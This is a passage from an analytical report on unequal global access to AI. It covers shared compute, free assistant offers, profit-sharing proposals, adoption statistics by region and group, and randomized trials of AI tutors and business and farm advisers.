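Countries too small to do this alone could share. Suppose ten countries each need 200 GPUs for five weeks a year. They could take turns using 200 chips instead of buying 2,000 that sit idle for nine tenths of the time. They would have to agree on who goes first, and each would need a fast connection and a legal way to send its data abroad. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed regional pools of this sort, paid for by governments, businesses and philanthropies.

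Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends "compute coalitions" for the same reason. It points to existing efforts, including Brazil's AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African initiative that prices its services in local currencies. Local prices matter because a university that pays for computing in dollars can lose much of its budget when its own currency falls. Chatham House does not expect such cooperation to counter American and Chinese dominance, but hopes it will make other countries less dependent on the United States and China.

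Advocates of "public AI" want public institutions to build and run models as they run libraries or broadcasters. One example is Apertus, a language model that two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing center released in September 2025 for anyone to download and adapt. Its developers also documented the training data, which companies seldom do. The case for a public model is that no company can withdraw it, raise its price or change what it does for commercial reasons.

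Public models are expensive because each one falls behind within a year or so and the public has to pay again for the next. They are also likely to lag the best commercial models, so users may go elsewhere. Guterres's report favors adapting open models, which costs far less than building new ones, but Chatham House notes that the choice is often between closed American systems and open Chinese ones. Public compute doesn't avoid the big companies entirely either, since much of the money goes to chipmakers.

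### Free and discounted assistants

AI companies have moved much faster than the funds by giving their assistants away or selling them in bulk to governments. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, which normally cost Rs 399 a month. Google gave 18 months of its paid Gemini plan to customers of Jio, India's largest mobile network, and the search company Perplexity made a similar deal with Jio's rival Airtel.

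Other deals are with governments. In September 2025, Estonia's AI Leap program, funded by the state and private donors, began giving older secondary school pupils and their teachers access to AI tools, starting with about 20,000 pupils. It also trains the teachers. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their assistants for $1 for the first year.

An offer like OpenAI's in India doesn't require a public fund to raise money, and because people already have phones, nobody has to build a room or repair a computer. The companies argue that using a good assistant is the quickest way for people to gain from AI, and they are plainly right about speed. Guterres's fund spent two years in discussion while the Indian offers reached a potential audience of hundreds of millions.

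The values companies give for such offers can be misleading, however. A free year of ChatGPT Go had a list price of Rs 4,788, which differs from what it cost OpenAI to provide and from what it was worth to someone who would never have paid Rs 399 a month. The first free years were due to run out in November 2026, when users would have to start paying or go back to the basic free version.

The offers are also a way to win customers. They can still be just as useful to the people who accept them, but this motive affects who gets an offer. A company has good reason to spend on India, with its enormous future market, and much less reason to spend on a small island or a country where few people are online. Guterres's report suggests that the UN could broker deals in which companies provide services cheaply in return for access to new markets and talent. Such deals might help a country that no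 company had approached, provided it had a market or talent that a company wanted.

The South Centre worries about dependence and asks countries to avoid being locked into one company's products. If a school system has written its lessons around one assistant, switching will be costly when the discount ends. Teachers could reduce that risk by using more than one assistant, but they would need more training.

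### Access to a tool and a share of its income

All the schemes so far give people or countries AI itself, or the means to make and use it, but no claim on what AI companies earn. Suppose a call center in Manila replaces 500 workers with an AI system. A free account on that system might help some of them find other work, but it won't pay their rent. A payment from the AI company's profits would give them money for rent, whether or not they ever used the system.

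The value of sharing access to AI, compared with sharing the income from it, depends on prices. Say an assistant saves a clinic $50 a month and costs the company $15 a month to run. If competition holds the price at $20, the clinic gains $30 and the company $5. A scheme that took a fifth of the company's profit would raise only $1, so access matters more. If a single seller charges $49, the clinic gains $1 and the company $34, and a fifth of the profit is $6.80. Sharing income therefore matters most if a few companies end up with lasting control of the market.

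Access also requires more of the recipient than money does. A farmer can benefit from a free assistant only if she has a phone, a signal and a question it can answer well, and can act on the answer. Giving her money requires only a way to pay her. But people can use an assistant today, while an income scheme has nothing to hand out until there are profits.

The United Nations report warns that poorer countries could become mere consumers of AI or suppliers of resources for it. It proposes building their AI capacity, in the hope that local companies will earn their own income. The South Centre makes a more direct claim on the money. It wants countries to treat the data that AI companies train on as a national resource, control its use and benefit fairly from it. Nobody has settled how to price one country's data in a model trained on text from all over the world.

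### Windfall clauses, dividends and joint projects

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at GovAI proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, meaning profits above a set share of world output. Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year and the clause takes a fifth of any profit above 1 percent of that, or $1.2 trillion. A company that earned $1 trillion would owe nothing. One that earned $1.5 trillion would owe $60 billion, 20 times the target for Guterres's fund. The $60 billion would come to about $7.50 each if shared equally among everyone on Earth, or $60 each if it went only to the poorest billion.

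The argument for signing early is that the promise costs a company almost nothing now, because no company has come close to such profits, and would earn it goodwill. Getting companies to sign would be much harder once they were making that much money. But a promise that costs so little may be worthless. A company could shift profits to a subsidiary that had not signed, and its shareholders might sue. The proposal also leaves open who would distribute the money. No leading AI company appears to have signed such a clause.

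OpenAI's old structure had some of the same purpose. From 2019 it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, instead received about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion, and said it would commit $25 billion to health and to protecting society from AI's risks. The stake could yield more than a cap would have. But the foundation decides how to give the money away, and nobody outside it has a right to a share.

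A public dividend would create such a right. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil income. The 2025 dividend was $1,000 per person. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed something similar in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would pay a yearly tax of 2.5 percent of their market value in their own shares, landowners would pay a similar tax in cash, and the resulting fund would pay every adult citizen. Altman thought people would support economic growth if they owned a piece of it.

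Companies object that such a tax discourages investment or drives them abroad. The government would also have a conflict of interest, because it would regulate companies whose share prices affected payments to its voters. Government ownership of shares also doesn't guarantee that citizens receive income. The US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but citizens get no checks from it.

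The larger gap is that a national dividend leaves out people in other countries. Altman's fund would pay Americans, but the call center workers in Manila would get nothing. An international project could share returns more widely if many countries owned it. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, suggested in 2025 that a joint project to build very advanced AI could copy Intelsat, the satellite organization that the United States and other countries founded in 1964. Members bought shares, which determined their votes and returns. The American member started with about 61 percent of the shares.

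That design gave the strongest country a reason to join, but countries with little to invest would earn little. If an AI project paid out $10 billion in a year, a poor country with 0.05 percent of the shares would receive $5 million. If the money were divided by population instead, a country of 20 million people would receive $25 million. The countries paying for the project would then have to accept less than they put in, and no government has offered to fund one on those terms.

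One objection governments raise to sharing chips and powerful models is that a rival or a criminal might misuse them. Sharing income avoids this objection.

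## Who uses AI and who receives subsidized compute

More than a billion people use an AI chatbot every week, and few of them got access through a public program. The figure comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up. It is approximate because companies don't publish comparable totals, and someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini is counted twice.

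Most of the evidence on who uses AI comes from companies that sell it. Microsoft estimates use by country, and OpenAI and Anthropic study their own customers' conversations.

### Richer and poorer countries

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot or image maker, in a given period. The figures for April to June come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the next edition. The "Global North" means roughly the richer countries and the "Global South" the poorer ones.

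| | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

Relative to its starting level, AI adoption grew 26 percent in the Global North and 24 percent in the Global South over the whole period, so poorer countries are gaining users quickly but not catching up. Microsoft wrote in May 2026 that adoption was growing more than twice as fast in the North, but it was comparing gains in percentage points.

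AI use in the South rose by about 3 percentage points in a little over 13 months. At that pace it would reach the North's present level in about four and a half years, or in about three years if it keeps growing by the same percentage instead. The North's level will presumably have risen by then. In the United Arab Emirates 70 percent of working-age people already use AI, so use elsewhere may still have a lot of room to grow.

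Internet access could explain up to about half of the gap. According to Microsoft, 90.1 percent of people in the North are online, compared with 65.7 percent in the South. Dividing AI users by internet users gives about 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and its internet users still used AI at today's rate, about 21 percent of its people would have used AI in early 2026 instead of 15.4 percent, closing 5.7 points of the 12.1-point gap. The true effect is probably smaller, since people still offline tend to be poorer and have less schooling than those already online.

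Even estimates of how many people are offline differ by nearly 700 million. The UN panel puts the share at 25 percent of the world, but Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that it was a third (Karim 2026, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*).

The rest of the gap must have other causes. Microsoft points to digital skills, which 70 percent of people have in the North and 48 percent in the South. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also cites poor data, weak management and weak institutions, and recommends cheap, specialized AI tools in local languages rather than trying to build the most advanced models.

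AI adoption also varies widely among the countries in these averages. South Africa reached 23.1 percent in early 2026, according to IT-Online, well above the world average of 17.8 percent. Thailand was among the fastest growers but had reached only 13.4 percent by mid-2026, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). The International AI Safety Report 2026 put adoption below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to Vietnam Investment Review.

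### How Microsoft counts

Microsoft starts with anonymized data from its own products. It then adjusts for each country's population, how many people are online, and how many use other devices and operating systems. The adjustment matters most in poor countries, where many people go online only by phone and never use a Microsoft product.

Estimates of AI use can depend heavily on assumptions about people who have only a phone. Suppose a country has 10 million working-age people, of whom 1 million use a computer, 3 million have only a phone, and the rest are offline. Microsoft can observe that 30 percent of the computer users use AI. If phone users do the same, the country has 1.2 million AI users, or 12 percent of its working-age population. If only 10 percent of phone users use AI, it has 600,000, or 6 percent. Microsoft's actual method is more careful, but the company still has to infer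 the behavior of people it has limited data on.

Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) lists further gaps in Microsoft's estimates. Microsoft gives some countries a regional average because it has too little data on them. Its coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China is also limited, so the 31 percent growth it reports for Iran, which it lists among the fastest-growing countries, deserves little confidence. The estimates also leave out AI built into other software, such as office programs.

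About 5.3 billion people are aged 15 to 64, so Microsoft's 18.8 percent comes to about a billion users, close to the UN panel's total. But the panel counts weekly users, while Microsoft counts anyone who used AI during a quarter, so Microsoft's figure should be a good deal higher. Either Microsoft's estimate is too low or the weekly totals count some people twice.

### Free versions, phones, languages and open models

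After village kiosks around Melur had been open for 10 to 18 months, about 5 percent of residents had ever used one. AI reached 16 percent of working-age adults in the Global South within four years of ChatGPT's launch, without donors having to open public access centers. This was possible because most of these people already had a phone and the assistants had free versions. The great majority of ChatGPT's users pay nothing.

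Microsoft credits better performance in local languages for much of the recent growth in AI use in Asia, which has 12 of the 15 countries where use is growing fastest. On one standard test of general knowledge, the accuracy of OpenAI's models in Japanese rose from about 50 percent to 80 percent between 2023 and 2024, and the gap with English shrank from 20 points to 9. Use in South Korea jumped after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean.

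This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mainly timing. Japan's government was also promoting AI in the same months, and both countries were rich and had good internet connections. The evidence would be stronger if the same jump had occurred in a poor country after models improved in its language. More than 7,000 languages exist, and the UN panel notes that developers train and test their models on only a small fraction of them.

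Open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, help both people who use free apps built on them and companies that run the models themselves. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek, a free Chinese assistant built on an open model, at two to four times the rate in other regions. Most of them were probably using the free app, so the price mattered to them rather than the ability to download the model. Downloading matters more to a local company that wants to adapt a model to its own language, run it on its own machines and keep its data in the country.

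No usage data separates the effects of price, phones, language and open models. The companies' figures also miss most of what people do with downloaded models, because developers cannot observe models running on other people's computers. The figures are therefore probably too low for places where local businesses build on open models, but nobody knows by how much.

### Income, sex, age and education

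Anthropic publishes a regular index of how people use its assistant, Claude. To compare countries, it divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, the same kind of ratio that measured capture at the Melur kiosks. In late 2025, India accounted for 5.8 percent of Claude use, the second-largest share of any country, according to Anthropic's brief on India. But India is so populous that its ratio in the September 2025 edition of the index was only 0.27, compared with 3.6 for the United States. Use was also concentrated within India.

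In that edition, countries with 1 percent higher income per person had about 0.7 percent more Claude use per person. On this pattern, a country with ten times the income per person would have about five times the use per person.

Claude use is a poor guide to AI use in general, because Claude is popular with programmers, Anthropic does not offer it everywhere, and its free version was much less widely known than ChatGPT's. The index is also based on a sample of conversations, not people, so a programmer who starts 100 conversations in a week counts as much as 100 students who each ask one question. A country with a few thousand busy software engineers can therefore score higher than one where many people use Claude now and then.

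The best data on individual users come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI and several universities, who inferred users' sex from their first names. Among users whose names could be classified, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent by the middle of 2025. Users of the village kiosks, by contrast, were mostly male throughout the years that researchers followed them. But the ChatGPT figures describe its users as a whole, and women could still be a minority in countries where fewer of them own a phone.

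ChatGPT's users were young, like the kiosks' customers. In OpenAI's study, by Chatterji and colleagues, people under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults. The true share of young people is higher, because the study left out anyone under 18. It also found faster growth in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones. Both this finding and Microsoft's data can be right, though they seem to conflict. A country that goes from 2 to 6 percent triples its use but gains only 4 percentage points, while one that goes from 20 to 30 percent grows by half but gains 10. OpenAI's study also covers only one product and an earlier period.

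Education had more effect on what people used ChatGPT for. Work accounted for 37 percent of messages from users without a bachelor's degree, 46 percent from those with one, and 48 percent from those with some postgraduate study. This partly reflects graduates' jobs, since a lawyer has more uses for a chatbot at work than a bricklayer does. The UN panel cites research on Latin America that found that the jobs with the most tasks generative AI could help with or take over are held mainly by educated city workers in formal employment.

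### Access, frequent use and use for work

Microsoft counts someone who tried a chatbot once in three months the same as someone who uses one all day. Suppose 30 of every 100 adults in one town use AI once a month, while 15 of every 100 in another use it daily. The first town would score twice as high on this measure, but the second would have about 15 times as many days of use.

In July 2025 ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users sent about 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. That average is not very informative, because a few heavy users can account for much of the total.

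Most of this use was unrelated to a job. Work-related ChatGPT messages more than tripled between June 2024 and June 2025, from about 213 million a day to 716 million, but personal use grew faster, so work's share of messages fell from 47 percent to 27 percent. The study covered only consumer accounts, so it missed people whose employers gave them a business version. Work and personal use are also hard to separate for a farmer or a market trader, since a question about a sick goat might count as either.

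Office software shows that access to AI can far exceed its use. Microsoft put its assistant, Copilot, into Windows and its Office programs, where hundreds of millions of people could see it. *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* (Vivek, 2026) reported that fewer than 4.5 percent of Microsoft's commercial customers paid for the full version, and far fewer used it every week. Three months later, *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that daily users had increased more than fivefold. Both reports can be true if Copilot had few daily users to begin with. The early figures alone would have made Copilot look like the unused computer centers in Guizhou, but the later growth suggests that judging it then would have been premature.

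People who have used AI for longer also seem to get more out of it. In the March 2026 edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026), which analyzed conversations from one week in February, people who had used Claude for six months or more succeeded at their tasks about 10 percent more often than newer users. PPC Land reports that the gap remained when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task, with the same model, in the same country.

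If practice makes people better at using AI, countries that started late will stay behind for some time even after they get access, which would fit the amplification thesis. But people who get poor results tend to give up, so those still using Claude after six months would do better than newcomers even if nobody learned anything. The Global Impact Study's interviews at public venues had the same problem. Early users may also have been more technical. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first conversation, including those who quit.

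Use may even out within a rich country before it does across the world. According to a summary of the March edition, *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), the top five American states had 24 percent of Claude use per person in early 2026, down from 30 percent six months earlier. Even so, Anthropic raised its estimate of the time until all states have nearly equal use from 2-5 years to 5-9 years. Use across countries became slightly more concentrated over the same months. This account is secondhand and covers only one product, but it matches the widening gap in Microsoft's data.

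### Use is not benefit

Children in Peru used computers much more after the government gave them laptops, but their test scores did not rise. The number of AI users likewise doesn't measure whether people are better off, because it leaves out whether the answers were correct, whether people could act on them, and what they would have done without AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe instead of searching for one is counted as a user but gains almost nothing, while a nurse who uses a chatbot once a year to identify a dangerous drug combination may gain a great deal.

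Anthropic comes closer to measuring benefit when it uses its own model to classify whether each conversation succeeded. But the classification is based only on the conversation, so a polished job application counts as a success even if the applicant never hears back. In April 2026 Anthropic also began asking people directly how AI was changing their work (Anthropic, 2026, June edition). That helps, but like any survey of users, it is weak evidence about people who never started using AI or who stopped.

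Usage data also leave out people who are affected by AI but don't use it, such as a call center worker who loses her job to an AI system or a patient whose doctor uses one to catch a disease early. A country with few users could therefore still gain or lose a lot from AI.

### Who received public computing time

People can use a consumer assistant with only a phone, but researchers need chips to train a model. The United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, according to the UN panel. China had 15 percent, and all other countries combined had 10 percent. India's mission and the American research resource pilot subsidize a small part of this, and their records cover institutions and companies more than the public.

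India has made some very large awards. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up, to build a large language model for Indian languages, and gave it access to 4,096 advanced Nvidia chips for six months. That is about 11 percent of the 38,000 chips that companies had offered by late 2025. By the autumn the government had chosen 12 teams to build models. It promised one of them, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, about Rs 989 crore in support, nearly a tenth of the mission's budget.

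Running 4,096 chips day and night for six months takes about 18 million chip-hours, enough to give 180,000 students 100 hours each. But the students could not train a large model with those separate hours, because that takes thousands of connected chips working together. So the size of Sarvam's award isn't by itself evidence of elite capture. The award is a bet that one good model will help more people than many small projects would, and the public will benefit only if people in India use that model in place of, or alongside, the free assistants they already have.

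The American pilot made more and smaller awards. It announced its first 35 projects in May 2024, 27 on computers funded by the National Science Foundation and eight on Department of Energy machines. By the summer of 2025, the foundation counted more than 400 research teams in the pilot. The pilot publishes a list of its projects with each one's lead researcher and institution, which is more than most telecentre programs recorded about their users.

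A list of awards can still hide how concentrated the computing time is. Suppose a scheme awards 50,000 chip-hours each to two large research universities and 1,000 each to eight small colleges. The small colleges receive 80 percent of the awards but about 7 percent of the computing time, so reporting only the number of awards would make the distribution look more even than it is.

The headline figures, which count chips offered in India and teams supported in the United States, don't measure how much capacity went unused. Suppose a scheme has 1,000 chips, which can supply 24,000 chip-hours a day. If it awards 18,000 of those hours and researchers use 9,000, it has awarded three quarters of its capacity, but more than 60 percent goes unused. Researchers may leave awarded hours unused because they are waiting for data or don't know how to use the machine.

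An idle chip costs taxpayers nothing in India, because the government pays only for hours that approved users rent. The chip's owner can rent it to somebody else, though the mission has then failed to reach the researchers it was meant for. In the United States, a government supercomputer costs nearly as much to run empty as full. Where companies donated the time, they would bear part of the loss.

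To judge either scheme, an evaluator would need the hours that each institution used, and a record of the applicants whom the scheme rejected.

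## Trials that gave people AI tools

Researchers have run many randomized trials of AI tools since 2023, mostly in schools and universities. Results range from gains of about a third of a standard deviation (SD) to losses of about the same size. Much of this variation seems to depend on whether someone organized how people used the tool or only gave them access to it.

### Gemini in Sierra Leone

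Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 math classes at 12 government-supported schools in one district of Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers picked half of the classes at random to use Google's AI model, Gemini, in two of their four weekly math periods for eight weeks in late 2025. Pupils worked in pairs at a shared tablet or computer. The teacher set the goal, wrote the opening prompts and led a class discussion afterward. Gemini ran in a mode that mostly asks pupils questions and rarely gives solutions.

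Pupils in the Gemini classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the others, enough to move the median pupil ahead of about 60 percent of the group. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing who had used Gemini.

Pupils who started with higher scores gained more. Google estimates that a pupil with an average starting score gained about 0.25 SD, one who started a standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 SD, and one who started a standard deviation below gained about 0.06 SD. Some of this gap may be a difference between grades. Grade 8 classes gained about 0.35 SD, while the grade 7 classes with Gemini did slightly worse than those without it. Both grades took the same tests, so the older pupils presumably started with higher scores. The weakest readers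 gained about as much as the rest in Google's data, although Google suspects that weak reading holds some pupils back.

Every teacher got a day of training, and each school had a monitor throughout, or one for every two Gemini classes. The monitors charged the devices, dealt with technical faults and reported missed lessons, which few telecentres could pay anyone to do. No class got the tablets and a monitor's help without Gemini, or Gemini without them, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the AI. Google itself calls the teachers' contributions as essential as Gemini's.

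Other African trials with scheduled sessions also found gains. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria by Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025), secondary pupils used Microsoft's Copilot after school for six weeks, with teachers guiding them. Their English improved by 0.23 SD, with the largest gains among girls and among pupils who were already doing well. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites a gain of about 0.36 SD in 11 Ghanaian schools, where pupils used a math tutor over WhatsApp in two school sessions a week.

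### A tutor that pupils seldom asked

Oreopoulos and Low's own trial covered 18 middle schools in one Tennessee district over two school years. The pupils were behind in math and already attended daily remedial sessions in small groups. In randomly chosen grades, they spent those sessions on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, where they could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Khanmigo gives hints and questions but not answers.

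The program raised math scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. Pupils who took part throughout the second year gained an estimated 0.14 SD. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear difference in gains between weaker and stronger pupils, though they could have missed a modest one.

The AI probably contributed little of this. Each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 SD. An earlier study of Khan Academy without the AI tutor found gains of about 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used it best. Nearly every pupil tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two thirds of practice days, and wrote to it in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

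In January 2026 Khan Academy made its AI tutor's chat window open automatically, but pupils' messaging did not detectably change. So the extra click to open it was not what had kept them away. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tutor was ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way."

The program was still good value at about $15 per pupil per year. Human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 SD, four or five times as much, but often costs several thousand dollars. Since practice without the AI seems to work about as well as the program, the low price is mainly a reason to offer the exercises.

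Pupils in Sierra Leone and Tennessee both used AI during scheduled lessons with an adult in the room. The lessons in Sierra Leone consisted of talking to Gemini, while pupils in Tennessee could finish the exercises without using the tutor. The two places differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove anything, but it fits what researchers have found elsewhere. According to LA School Report, pupils in a Stanford study of another AI tutor averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although the schools had expected two half-hour sessions.

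A trial in India tested the value of support more directly, though with Khan Academy's practice software rather than a chatbot. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, by Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, covers 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh. All the schools could use the software, and the researchers varied how much help they got using it. As the title suggests, the help made a large difference.

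### Conflicting results from universities

The worst result for AI tutors comes from a trial at the University of Maryland in fall 2025. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports that researchers randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add an AI assistant to their courses, which had 2,379 students in total. Where instructors taught sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Across all courses they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, though this result is less certain. Students with the assistant also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to college.

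Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that these losses can't have come from using the assistant. Only about 15 percent of the students with access ever opened it, and 40 percent of those had a single session. If the whole 0.29 SD loss had fallen on the users, their grades would have dropped by an average of 0.29 ÷ 0.15, or about 1.9 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3 percent.

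A few chatbot sessions are very unlikely to have done so much damage. With only 15 instructors in each group, differences in how they taught and graded could account for some of the gap. Announcing an official assistant might also have encouraged students to rely on other chatbots, which the researchers did not control. Either way, the trial is poor evidence that AI tutoring harms students, because so little tutoring took place. The assistant gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had it set to coach students instead at the end of the term.

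*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found the opposite. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, which had about 7,200 students. Scores on supervised exams, mostly taken on paper, rose by 0.32 standard deviations relative to comparison classes, with a wide plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59. An instructor who designs a tool for a course has good reason to build the course around it, whereas the Maryland instructors mostly left a ready-made assistant on its default setting.

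Students also learn from AI without a teacher when someone arranges for them to use it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic in supervised sessions. Those with ordinary AI tools scored 0.27 SD higher on later tests taken without AI, and the gain was still there a week later, though their essays barely improved. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors and human tutors raised scores equally on questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school.

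*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found a learning gain of 0.23 standard deviations among 334 university students preparing for an exam. According to a summary, *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, the gains went to students who knew less beforehand and to those who were better at managing their own studying.

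Access to AI tools can also do harm when people use them to avoid the work. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high school pupils with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on an exam taken without it. Pupils whose version gave hints instead of answers did not do worse.

### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known trial with small businesses. The trial ran for five months with 640 Kenyan business owners. Some, chosen at random, could ask an adviser built on GPT-4 for help over WhatsApp. The others got a standard business guide, according to ICTworks (2024), a site about technology in international development.

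The adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners who had been doing poorly did nearly 10 percent worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have done more than 15 percent better. If one shop earned $100 a month and another earned $300, changes of that size would leave them earning about $90 and $345, widening the gap between them from $200 to about $255.

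The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different suggestions. The stronger owners were therefore apparently better at telling which suggestions suited their business, and the weaker owners had no one to help them choose.

This is an early result from a 2023 model, and current models are far better. A better model would presumably give the owner fewer bad suggestions to sort through. The benefit would still depend on what she told it and whether she could afford to follow its advice. The gap between the two groups is firmer evidence than the change in either one, since the researchers are cautious about the gain among stronger owners.

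### Farms and clinics

Trials of AI advice for farmers are larger, but most are at an earlier stage. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* will test in 600 villages in Kenya's Nakuru County whether the chatbot Farmer.Chat improves farmers' knowledge, yields and income. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* covers 240 maize-growing villages in northern Nigeria. All of its farmers can use the tool, so it will provide more evidence on how to present advice than on the value of access.

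The Ethiopian trial described in *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* is the most useful for separating the effect of a tool from the effect of the people who help others use it. It covers 317 villages and compares places where government farm advisers get training with places where they also introduce the app to farmers. It runs until the end of 2027.

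For now the farming evidence comes mainly from field surveys. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) found that less educated farmers understood less of the tools' advice, and that half of the farmers who did not act on it lacked the money or supplies. Similarly, middlemen and larger farmers had gained from Gyandoot's crop prices because they had the means to act on them. The International Food Policy Research Institute's *Selling more rather than growing more* (2026) reports that farmers valued digital advice more for selling their crops than for growing them. This fits the success of the e-Choupal kiosks, where a buyer would purchase crops at the posted price.

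In health, Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied a tool at 15 clinics in Nairobi that checks clinicians' decisions and warns them of possible mistakes. Over nearly 40,000 patient visits, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Patients did not report feeling significantly better. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study. The researchers wrote that the results required active efforts to get clinicians to use the tool. Patients did not have to use AI themselves, because trained clinicians used it for their care.

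### When less skilled workers gain most

Studies of office work had suggested that AI helps the least skilled workers most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) followed more than 5,000 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their company introduced an AI that suggested replies. Agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents improved most, while the best got only slightly faster and their quality dropped a little. The company introduced the tool in stages and didn't randomly assign who got it first, but randomized trials have found the same pattern. In a trial with 758 management consultants, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) found that AI improved the work of below-average consultants by 43 percent and of above-average ones by 17 percent.

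Oreopoulos and Low cite a 2025 trial by Rose Wang and colleagues in which human tutors got live suggestions from an AI. The suggestions raised the share of students who mastered a topic by four percentage points, with the largest gains for the least experienced tutors.

A newer trial, with schoolteachers, had the opposite result. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, calls it one of the first randomized trials of AI in teaching. Students whose teachers got an AI assistant felt less motivated to learn. The students of teachers who were already weaker suffered most, and they also scored lower on their final exams, according to FutureEd, an education think tank. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suspects that teachers were using the AI as a crutch.

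The difference may lie in what counts as a good result. A customer wants a correct answer, whoever thought of it, so an inexperienced agent can do well by sending the AI's suggestion. A teacher who hands out an AI's lesson plan saves an hour, but students learn only if the teacher understands the lesson and teaches it well. Running a shop is closer to teaching than to answering support calls. The consultants' trial also fits this explanation. On a task chosen because AI would get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

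### The amplification thesis

| Trial or study | Help besides the AI | Average result | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils' math, Sierra Leone | Teacher-led lessons, monitors | +0.26 SD | Pupils already ahead |
| Pupils' English, Nigeria | Teacher-guided sessions | +0.23 SD | Pupils already ahead, girls |
| Pupils' math, Tennessee | Scheduled practice | +0.06 to 0.08 SD | No clear difference |
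| College grades, Maryland | Very little | −0.29 to −0.37 SD, doubtful | Students with college-educated parents lost less |
| Exam preparation, 334 students | Supervised session | +0.23 SD | Students who knew less, self-disciplined students |
| Business owners, Kenya | None | No clear effect | Stronger owners |
| Support agents | Set tasks, managers | +15 percent output | Less skilled agents |
| Schoolteachers | Not a factor tested | Students less motivated | Students of stronger teachers lost less |

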